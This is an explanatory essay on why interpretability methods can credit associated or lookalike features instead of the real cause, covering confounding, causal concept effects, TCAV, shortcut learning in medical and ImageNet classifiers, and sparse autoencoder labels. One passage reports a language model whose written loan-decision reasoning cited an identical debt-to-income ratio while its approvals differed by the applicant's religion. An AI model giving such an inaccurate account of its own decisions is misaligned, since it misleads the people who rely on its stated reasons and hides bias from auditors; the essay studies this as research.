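# When explanations name associated or lookalike things rather than the actual cause

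## What does it mean for an explanation to name the wrong cause?

An explanation of an AI model is a statement, usually in ordinary words, about what produced the model's output or what some part of the model does. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input (a photograph, a loan application, a question) into an output through a very large number of arithmetic steps. The numbers in those steps are set by training rather than by a programmer, so nobody can look up the reason for a decision. Researchers have built several kinds of methods to produce explanations. Some score how much a human concept, such as "striped", matters to an image classifier. Others attach a short description to a single component inside the model, or translate the model's internal numbers into a paragraph of English. Language models, which chatbots are built on, also write out reasons for their own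 answers. Engineers and auditors use all of these to check whether a model is fit for use.

Each method produces a *label*, a word or sentence that names something, and the label can be wrong even if it fits every example anyone looks at. The label should name the *causal feature*, which is the property that changes the model's output (or, for a component, how strongly that component responds) when it alone is changed. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what produced the output, but an unfaithful explanation can still sound right.

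That definition requires "everything else held fixed", but in real data hardly anything stays fixed. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, imagine a classifier that rates the sentiment of news articles. Articles about a controversial politician also tend to contain loaded adjectives. If articles that name the politician get low scores, the classifier may be responding to the name, which would suggest a political bias, to the adjectives, or to both. The correlation between name and score cannot show which. This mixing of effects, caused by properties varying together in the data, is called *confounding*.

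The remedy is an *intervention*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as setting a variable by a process that overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves the rest of the system alone. A drug trial does this by using a coin flip to assign the drug. Ordinarily, a patient's education and insurance influence whether they take a drug. The coin flip removes that influence, so a difference in outcomes between the two groups is evidence that the drug caused it.

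Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, apply the same idea to image classifiers. Write I for an image, f(I) for the classifier's score, and C for a concept that is present (1) or absent (0). The *causal concept effect* of C is then

E[f(I) | do(C=1)] − E[f(I) | do(C=0)]

Here E is an average over images, and do(C=1) means that someone has put the concept into the image, rather than selecting images that already contained it. Without the two do's, the formula becomes E[f(I) | C=1] − E[f(I) | C=0], which is the average score of images that happen to contain the concept minus the average score of those that don't. This difference is much easier to compute, but it includes the effects of any confounders.

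### Cars and bicycles

Goyal and colleagues motivate the formula with a bicycle classifier whose training images show cars and bicycles together so often that their presence has a correlation of 0.8. The following constructed example uses the same correlation.

In a set of 1,000 street images, 500 show a bicycle. Cars appear in 450 of those 500 and in 50 of the others. The *bicycle model* scores an image 1 if it contains a bicycle and 0 if it doesn't, whatever else is in the picture. Of the 500 images with a car, 450 also have a bicycle, so their average score is 0.9. Of the 500 without a car, 50 have a bicycle, so their average is 0.1. A tool that ranks concepts by the gap between these averages, here 0.8, will put "car" near the top of its list. But the average over all 1,000 images is 0.5 whether someone pastes a car into every image or erases every car, because half of the images still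 contain a bicycle, so the causal concept effect of cars on this model is zero.

The *car model* responds only to cars. It gives 0.9 to any image with a car and 0.1 to any image without.

| | Bicycle model | Car model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, images that have a car | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average score, images that have no car | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average after adding a car to every image | 0.5 | 0.9 |
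| Average after erasing every car | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Causal concept effect of cars | 0 | 0.8 |

Someone who sees only the top two rows cannot tell which model produced them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses like this, which nobody can tell apart given the interactions they have had with the model. Editing the images separates the two models at once. (In this small example there is a cheaper way. Anyone who has also marked the bicycles can look at the 100 images that show only one of the two objects, and there the models disagree sharply. That route closes when such exceptions are missing, or when the real causal feature is something nobody thought to mark.)

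A model could also use both objects, for example by giving a score of 1 to any image that shows a bicycle or a car. Erasing the car from one of the 450 images that contain both doesn't change the score, because the bicycle is still there. Over the whole set, though, cars have an effect of 0.5, because the average score is 1 with a car in every image and 0.5 with none. A question about the average effect can therefore have a different answer from a question about one image. Joshi and colleagues arrange such questions on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (do cars go with high scores?), the next is intervention (does adding cars raise scores?), and the highest is the counterfactual (would this particular image have scored lower without its car?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above.

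The formula also assumes, as Goyal and colleagues state, that one can change a single concept and leave all the others as they were. This fails for concepts that exclude each other, such as noon and midnight. Even where it holds in principle, the edit itself must not alter anything else. Pasting a car on top of the bicycle would lower the bicycle model's score by hiding the bicycle, but a careless reader would attribute the drop to the presence of the car.

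### False alarms and misses

Labels for these models can be wrong in two opposite ways. Labeling the bicycle model "car" is a *false alarm*, because the label names an association that the model ignores. Labeling the car model "bicycle" is a *miss*, because the label names the legitimate feature while the model uses the association. The car model relies on a *shortcut*, an associated feature that the model uses and that fails when the association breaks, as it would on a motorway. (A related term is *proxy*, a property that stands in for another in a decision, as a postcode can for ethnicity.) A false alarm may lead a team to retrain or discard a sound model. After a miss, a faulty model goes into use with a reassuring label, and I expect few readers to question a label they hoped to see.

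Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms and misses separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. They trained some models that depended on a planted signal, such as a tag, and others that did not. To measure false alarms, they compared the explanations for the two kinds of model on images containing the signal. If these look alike, the method points to the signal even when the model ignores it. To measure misses, they used a "cause-for-concern" measure, which compares the explanations on ordinary images without the signal. If these are very similar, the engineer gets no warning. Methods that highlight influential pixels were prone to false alarms, and no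 method tested could conclusively reveal a signal that the user did not already know about.

Tools in current use still raise false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) audited a skin-cancer model whose training images never included a particular artifact, a microscope lens. They inserted the artifact into a growing share of the melanoma images in the audit set, without changing the model. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a model's internal numbers, came to assign the artifact up to 12% of the total importance it divided among the concepts.

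### Three kinds of wrong name

An *associated feature* often occurs together with the causal feature in the data, as cars do with bicycles. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical bird classifier in which the concept "has red plumage" is active on every image of a cardinal, but "has crest" drives the prediction. An explanation that names red plumage as the cause is wrong, and more photographs of red, crested cardinals will never reveal the mistake. Under the criterion in *Probing the Probes* (2025), such a correlation is spurious if the feature predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it.

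A *lookalike* is something that resembles the causal feature, and the two don't have to appear in the same image. They may be similar in appearance, in wording or in the embedding (the list of numbers by which a model represents an item, with similar items close together). Suppose one component of a street classifier responds to mopeds, and someone labels it "bicycle" after glancing at some thumbnails. Comparing its responses to mopeds and bicycles would reveal the error, whereas comparing mopeds with empty roads would not. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses near misses to score labels for language models. A label passes only if at least 80% of the prompts that fit it activate the component and at least 80% of prompts with a similar meaning that don't fit it leave the component inactive.

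A *stereotyped reason* is the one people expect for that kind of decision, whether or not it had any effect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other. Its written reasoning for both decisions focused on the debt-to-income ratio, described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. The ratio may well matter to the model in general, but it was identical in the two versions, so it cannot explain why the decisions differ. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports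 a similar case, in which models rated the reliability of a participant's word and gave the same justification for ratings from 0.5 to 1.0.

### Which question does the label answer?

Some labels mislead because readers take them as answers to a different question, and explaining how requires a few terms. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes *activations* as the long lists of numbers that a language model works with between the words it receives and the words it produces. A *neuron* is one position in such a list. Anthropic has explained elsewhere that single neurons are hard to label because each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, each a fixed combination of neurons, using only a few at a time. These directions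 are called *sparse autoencoder features*. A *unit* is anything inside the model that someone can label in this way, whether a neuron or a learned direction.

A label may describe what in the input changed the decision, what activates a unit, or what the unit does to the output. Liu and colleagues describe one such unit, a feature in Google's small language model Gemma 2 that activates on text about tourism. When they amplified it, names such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia became more likely in the output. "Tourism" is a good label for what activates this unit, and "holiday destinations" is a good label for what it promotes. Neither label shows whether the word "tourism" in a particular prompt altered the model's reply. Testing that requires changing the prompt. If the word affects the reply through this unit, the unit is a *causal mediator*, an internal value through which an input property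 affects the output.

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how the output changes. It can show how much a feature's effect on the output differs from what the feature detects in the input. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered with a feature that activates strongly on the word "primary". Moderate amplification had no visible effect, but strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair", amplified by a suitable amount, produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In both sizes of Gemma 2 that they sampled, features rarely scored high both at detecting input and at driving output.

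Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a matching weakness in the usual way of labeling a unit, which is to show another language model the texts that activate it most. These labels generally described the unit's effect on the output less well than labels based on the output did. One of their features activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war (as in "trade war" or "bidding war"), so "business" or "war" alone would describe only half of what it does.

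Liu and colleagues examined 215 features for which they had well-supported descriptions of both what activates the feature and what it promotes. In 70.7% of them, the two descriptions differed in meaning. Most of the differing pairs had a sensible link, such as tourism and Malibu. For a few, the evidence could not establish a link. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, also notes that features with clear activation descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects.

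Each question therefore needs its own evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that the activations statistically encode it. A higher one is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The highest is that the account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. Researchers commonly score a label by how well it predicts when a unit will activate on new text, but correct predictions do not reach the level of intervention. Joshi and colleagues class them as evidence of association, the same kind of evidence as the 0.9 and 0.1 of the street images.

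## When does a model itself rely on the associated thing?

The car model in the street example would sort nine in ten images correctly without responding to bicycles. An explanation that labels this model "car" is correct, although it looks like a mistake of the explanation method. The fault is in the model. Researchers call the process that produces such models *shortcut learning*. Some also speak of "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and failed once he could not see their faces.

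### How a model learns a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly: use shape, use location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the intended rule, and the network learned location.

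The usual check did not reveal this. Developers test the finished model on a random part of their data that they set aside before training. Here the test pictures had the stars in the same corners as the training pictures, so the network did very well. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its performance fell to the level of guessing. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut when it works on the usual test data but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work.

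The network relied on location rather than shape because of how it was trained and designed. Training changes a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. With the most common loss for classifiers, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, because correct predictions leave little to improve. The usual training procedure also favours simple functions. Which functions are simple depends on the network's design. This one had separate connections for every pixel, which made location easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have used this shortcut.

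Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution, but they also say that researchers poorly understand how design, data, loss and training procedure combine to make a solution easy. Without an independent measure of ease, we mostly find out which rule was easiest by seeing which one the network learned, so the conclusion is less informative than it sounds. They make a more practical point about data, which is that adding more cow photographs doesn't remove grass as a shortcut for recognizing cows if most of the added cows are also standing on grass.

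*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a simple test for shortcuts in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B. The cues are irrelevant to the tasks, but a robot can succeed by looking at the cue and ignoring the instruction. The test swaps the cues, so task A comes with cue B and task B with cue A. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of test runs in which the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training.

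### How researchers established the cause in earlier cases

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network. They performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. But when the researchers traced the predictions back to the pixels, they found that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner, which users of the benchmark had overlooked for years.

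The highlighted pixels led the researchers to suspect that the older classifier relied on the tag, so they tested this by editing images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier detected a horse. So the tag can decide the older classifier's answer, but we don't know for what share of horse photographs it does, because the researchers showed these edits only on example images and did not report how often the answer flips across the whole benchmark.

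Only one horse photograph in five had the tag, but it had so much influence because it was distinctive to horse photographs. Its presence was almost enough to identify a horse. For many of the other horses, the older classifier relied on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. It recognized boats by the water, and when given a shipwreck on land it answered "aeroplane". The neural network used shortcuts too. It recognized aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the researchers' software had added to make the photographs square, and its output changed strongly when they filled the strips differently.

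In medicine, the association often comes from how hospitals collect images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University. The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients only by hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. A network trained on images from both systems reached 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, where knowing the hospital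 system doesn't help.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of these two systems. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
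| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the disease in the training data, the model did better on new images from the hospitals it was trained on and mostly did worse on images from Indiana. The experiment changed the training data but not the X-rays themselves, so it doesn't show which parts of an image reveal the hospital. A separate network, trained to recognize the hospital system, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One of its strongest clues was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but it didn't need the token. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. "Metal token" would therefore be too narrow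 a label for this shortcut, and covering the token would probably not remove it.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a type of COVID-19 detector that was then common and tested it on edited X-rays. The positive training images came from figures in publications and other web sources, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital, so every systematic difference between the sources coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. The models lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped the small markers that indicate the patient's left or right side. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped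 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control, hardly any had so large an effect.

The lungs also contained usable evidence, and the models may have used some of it. But DeGrave and colleagues attribute most of the performance to shortcuts, including some that a test at another hospital would not catch. For instance, patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data too.

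Each of these studies tested a suspicion about one task. Two other groups searched for shortcuts throughout ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that is widely used to train classifiers. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined 232 categories and, for each one, the five neurons in a single network that contributed most to it. They showed crowd workers the photographs that activated each neuron most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted. In 160 of the 1,160 cases, most workers judged that the region was background or a separate object.

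Singla and Feizi then added noise to such regions and tested standard classifiers. One classifier recognized drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on a region such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a part of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes were an extreme case, but across all the categories tested, noise on the surroundings lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the object, which ideally would matter far more to an object recognizer.

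Adding noise makes the picture unnatural, and the noise can spill over from the water onto the duck. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) avoided these problems by using real photographs that contained the suspected feature without the object. It reports 322 such features in 233 categories. Classifiers labeled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They even labeled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet category. Feeders were fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, but like the copyright tag, they appeared in no other category.

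The group collected 75 photographs for each of 100 of the features and measured how well a classifier's score separated them from photographs of the real object. The average AUC was 0.630 for the network used in the search and 0.882 for the best of the listed classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet set. Several classifiers with much larger training sets scored between 0.91 and 0.93. The group had kept only photographs that fooled at least two of four classifiers, so these scores are good for comparing models, but everyday photographs would mislead a model less often than the scores imply.

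### When is context legitimate evidence?

The two ImageNet surveys disagree about what counts as a fault. Singla and Feizi call a feature spurious if it tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it, so water is never a proper reason to call a bird a drake. Neuhaus and colleagues allow a feeder in the image to make a classifier more confident that it shows a hummingbird, and call the feature harmful only if the feeder alone is enough to produce that answer.

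People also use context, which supports the lenient view. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, although their answers suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the contribution of the spurious features from their network, its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test fell by 0.6 percentage points. They attributed some of the new errors to categories such as "puck" and "balance beam", where the cropped test photographs often show only the surroundings and not the object. Guessing "puck" from the surroundings may help someone sort sports photographs by subject, but it is an error if the system has to locate the puck.

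The strict view is best supported by cases where the context exists because somebody already knew the answer. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays labeled with this condition often show a tube. A model that detects tubes might perform well in every hospital that tests it, because doctors everywhere use this treatment. In an emergency department, it could still miss the patients who need the diagnosis, those who have just arrived and have no tube yet. Testing on data from more hospitals would not expose the fault unless someone tested untreated patients separately.

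So judging a model's reliance on an association means checking whether the association will hold for the people or images on which the decision matters, and whether the object overrides the context when they conflict, as it should with the bee on the feeder. It isn't enough to check whether the feature belongs to the object's definition or whether the model succeeds on new data. Even a reliable association can be unacceptable for other reasons. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's gender from the name of a women's college.

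Justified or not, a model's reliance on chest tubes makes "chest tube" the faithful label for it.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, still infer objects from their surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with images that lacked the object in question. The unmodified model wrongly reported the object in 61.2% of images showing only a typical background, 64.8% of images from which an editing tool had erased the object, and 56.0% of images showing only an associated cue. Extra training designed to weaken such associations reduced these rates to between 12% and 23%. The paper also notes that context occasionally helps recognition.

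*PragMatch* (2026) gives stronger evidence of cause because it changes only a few words. Its models had to decide whether a caption was sarcastic about its image. When the caption was unrelated to the image, the correct answer was "not sarcastic". Inserting a few cue words cut the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small open model, on these unrelated pairs from 85.9% to as low as 9.4%. Two models answered "not sarcastic" to nearly everything, so the inserted words had little chance to change their answers. A stable answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, unless the model can also give the other answer when it should.

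Language models that use tools can show a similar dependence. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted a marker, worded like a web index entry, in some of the factual questions used to train a model with access to web search. When the same marker appeared in mathematics problems, the paper's measure of unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another. The reverse experiment planted programming-related markers in mathematics training problems and tested them on factual questions. Needless use of code barely changed on one set of questions (−0.3 and +0.7) and rose modestly, by 3.8, on another. The training data had the same imbalance in both experiments, so the strength of an association in the data is not enough to predict whether a model will use it.

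Shortcuts also affect language models' answers and their confidence in them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems and found that they skipped steps more often when a number in the problem was directly correlated with the solution. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that associations in training text can lead models to give the same wrong answer consistently and with high confidence. Common detectors of false statements miss these errors because they rely on signs of hesitation or inconsistency. The errors persist in larger models.

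*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists documented shortcuts in medical imaging, including the hospital, the scanner's maker, surgical ink on the skin, chest drains and signals that people cannot see. *RoentMod* (2025) tests for shortcuts with edited versions of real chest X-rays, and its results indicate that leading models for detecting several conditions may rely on shortcuts. It suggests that one cause, which has received little attention, may be that conditions occur together, so a model can use signs of one in place of signs of another.

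Better data can give a model fewer shortcuts to rely on. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to look only for differences between positive and negative COVID-19 images in properties such as sharpness and contrast. The networks detected such differences in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason.

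The recent percentages come from small open models, planted cues and deliberately difficult images. They show that shortcut learning did not end with the classifiers of 2019, but they don't measure how often it occurs in the strongest models of late 2026. Shortcut learning remains hard to reduce when training supplies only correct answers without reasons, as *MVI-Bench* (2025) points out. According to *SPELUNKA* (2026), an earlier obstacle is that nobody has a list of a model's associations in advance, so nobody knows which ones to test.

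Explanation methods could supply candidates for that list. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) asked a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays and ranked the concepts behind its answers. One top concept, "wiring", was active on images with pacemaker wires and ECG leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut, which is plausible because doctors attach such leads to patients they are worried about. But abnormal X-rays would contain more wires even if the model ignored them, just as high-scoring street images contained more cars. A high rank is a good reason to erase the wires from some of the images and see whether the answers change.

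## Why can a concept score credit something the model ignores?

A ranking like the one that put "wiring" near the top starts with a score for each concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known way to compute such scores, *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV calculates how the model's output would respond to a small change in the activations. It seems to avoid the problem with the street images because it doesn't compare the average scores of images with and without a concept. But the analyst first has to find a change that stands for the concept, and that change can also reflect an associated feature.

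### How TCAV works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras.

1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. The sets can be small. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one chosen layer, which is one stage of the network's calculation.
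3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the *concept activation vector* (concept vector for short).
4. For each zebra picture, the analyst calculates whether the network's zebra score would rise if the activations moved a tiny step in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

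Write a(x) for the activations that picture x produces, h for the part of the network that turns activations into the zebra score, and v for the concept vector. The sensitivity of the zebra score to the concept on picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how much the score changes per unit of change in each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Then

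TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

A score of 1 means that the step raises the zebra score on every zebra picture, even if only slightly. The standard score uses only the sign of S(x), though Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use its size.

Many of the concept scores for two widely used image classifiers matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others suggested biases. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

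### How an associated feature enters the vector

The classifier in step 3 can use any difference between the two sets of pictures, not just stripes. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of CEOs and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The three most similar were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. The researchers suggest sorting pictures this way to reveal biases in the examples used to build a vector.

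The car and bicycle example shows how such a vector affects the score. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 if the image contains a bicycle, and the second is 1 if it contains a car. The bicycle model's output is the first activation, so its gradient is (1, 0) on every image. The average activations are (0.9, 1) for the 500 images with a car and (0.1, 0) for the 500 without, because bicycles appear in 90% of the first set and 10% of the second. An analyst subtracts the second average from the first to get the "car" vector, (0.8, 1). The sensitivity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 1 = 0.8 on every image. Because it is always positive, "car" gets a TCAV score of 1.0 even though the model ignores cars.

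A much weaker association would give the same score. If bicycles appeared in 51% of the images with cars and 49% of the others, the vector would be (0.02, 1). The sensitivity would fall to 0.02 but remain positive everywhere, so the score would stay at 1.0.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that several methods for finding a concept vector give roughly the same result as subtracting averages. They treat the vector as random because it depends on which examples the analyst happens to draw. For two recent methods, its expected value is the average activation of the concept examples minus that of the other examples, apart from a scaling factor. Ridge regression, an older method, comes close to the same vector when the analyst sets it to penalize large weights heavily. So a feature that is more common in the concept examples than in the others will usually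 affect the vector.

Some classifiers would avoid the error in the two-activation example, because the car activation separates the sets perfectly and the bicycle activation adds nothing. Real concepts are rarely so easy to separate. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy. When the concept's own activations don't separate the sets perfectly, an associated feature helps the classifier and receives some weight.

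Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on a network whose use of colour they could measure exactly. Each image showed one bar, and the network had to say whether it was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. When the researchers changed only the colour of a bar, the network gave the same answer, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

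| Share of red among horizontal / vertical bars | Causal effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The two columns of results have different scales, so a TCAV score of 0.76 doesn't mean an effect of 0.76. But a network that ignores colour and one that depends on it heavily can both score 1.0. For the 60/40 split, Goyal and colleagues also computed the difference between the average outputs for red and green bars. It was 0.21, about what the split alone produces when the network classifies the bars correctly.

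The result was similar with photographs. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into 60% of the bathroom pictures and 40% of the shower pictures used to train a classifier. The object had a small effect of 0.13 on the output but a TCAV score of 0.723. They chose bathrooms and showers because these are easy to confuse, and classifiers learned to ignore the object when two kinds of scene were easy to tell apart.

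### Entangled concept vectors

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector *entangled* with a second concept if it also separates examples of that second concept from non-examples. Let v₁ be the vector for "red", a₂⁺ the activations for any picture with a triangle, and a₂⁻ the activations for any picture without one. The "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if

a₂⁺ · v₁ > a₂⁻ · v₁

for every such pair of pictures. The label "red" is then incomplete, and a score computed with this vector mixes the model's sensitivity to red with its sensitivity to triangles.

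To study the consequences, they created Elements, a collection of artificial images that each contain several small shapes with different colours and textures. In the first version, every combination was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could have other colours too. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. They trained a network on each version and compared the directions of the concept vectors. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and were slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

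One class was "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. In the first version, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, the slight similarity was enough to give red a high score too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to use red. A network that required red would have missed the striped triangles of other colours, although perfect accuracy can't exclude a small influence that never changes the classification.

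A concept's vector also encodes the absence of concepts that cannot occur with it. The "red" vector pointed away from "blue" and "green", because a shape can have only one colour. A high score for red could therefore partly reflect a model's response to the absence of blue.

#### The other set of pictures

A concept vector is named after its concept examples, but it depends just as much on the pictures they are compared with. Nicolson and colleagues tested a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessel patterns. With random skin images as negatives (the pictures without the concept), the classifiers in step 3 were right only 50–65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So the researchers switched to images that experts had marked as lacking the sign, and accuracy rose to 60–75%.

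Concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. The vector for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity to all the others. The researchers suspect this happened because the two concepts had the same negative examples. The subtraction that Schnoor and colleagues describe makes this plausible, because if the negative examples show no vessel pattern, both differences contain "has a visible vessel pattern", whether the pattern is regular or irregular.

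The problem didn't show in the TCAV scores. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular or atypical signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues judged that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores. A reviewer who accepted the scores because they agreed with medical knowledge would have relied on vectors that probably didn't represent their labels.

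### Different pictures, different explanations

Researchers often take both sets of pictures from a *probe dataset*, a collection in which people have already marked the concepts. Few such collections exist, so researchers tend to use whichever is available. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, once with probe images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal.

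Researchers used a simple method to predict a classifier's output from concepts marked in two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the main concepts behind "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The method rated dogs as important for recognizing a cornfield only when it used Pascal. The researchers also labeled 123 individual neurons with each collection, and 60 of them received very different labels. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

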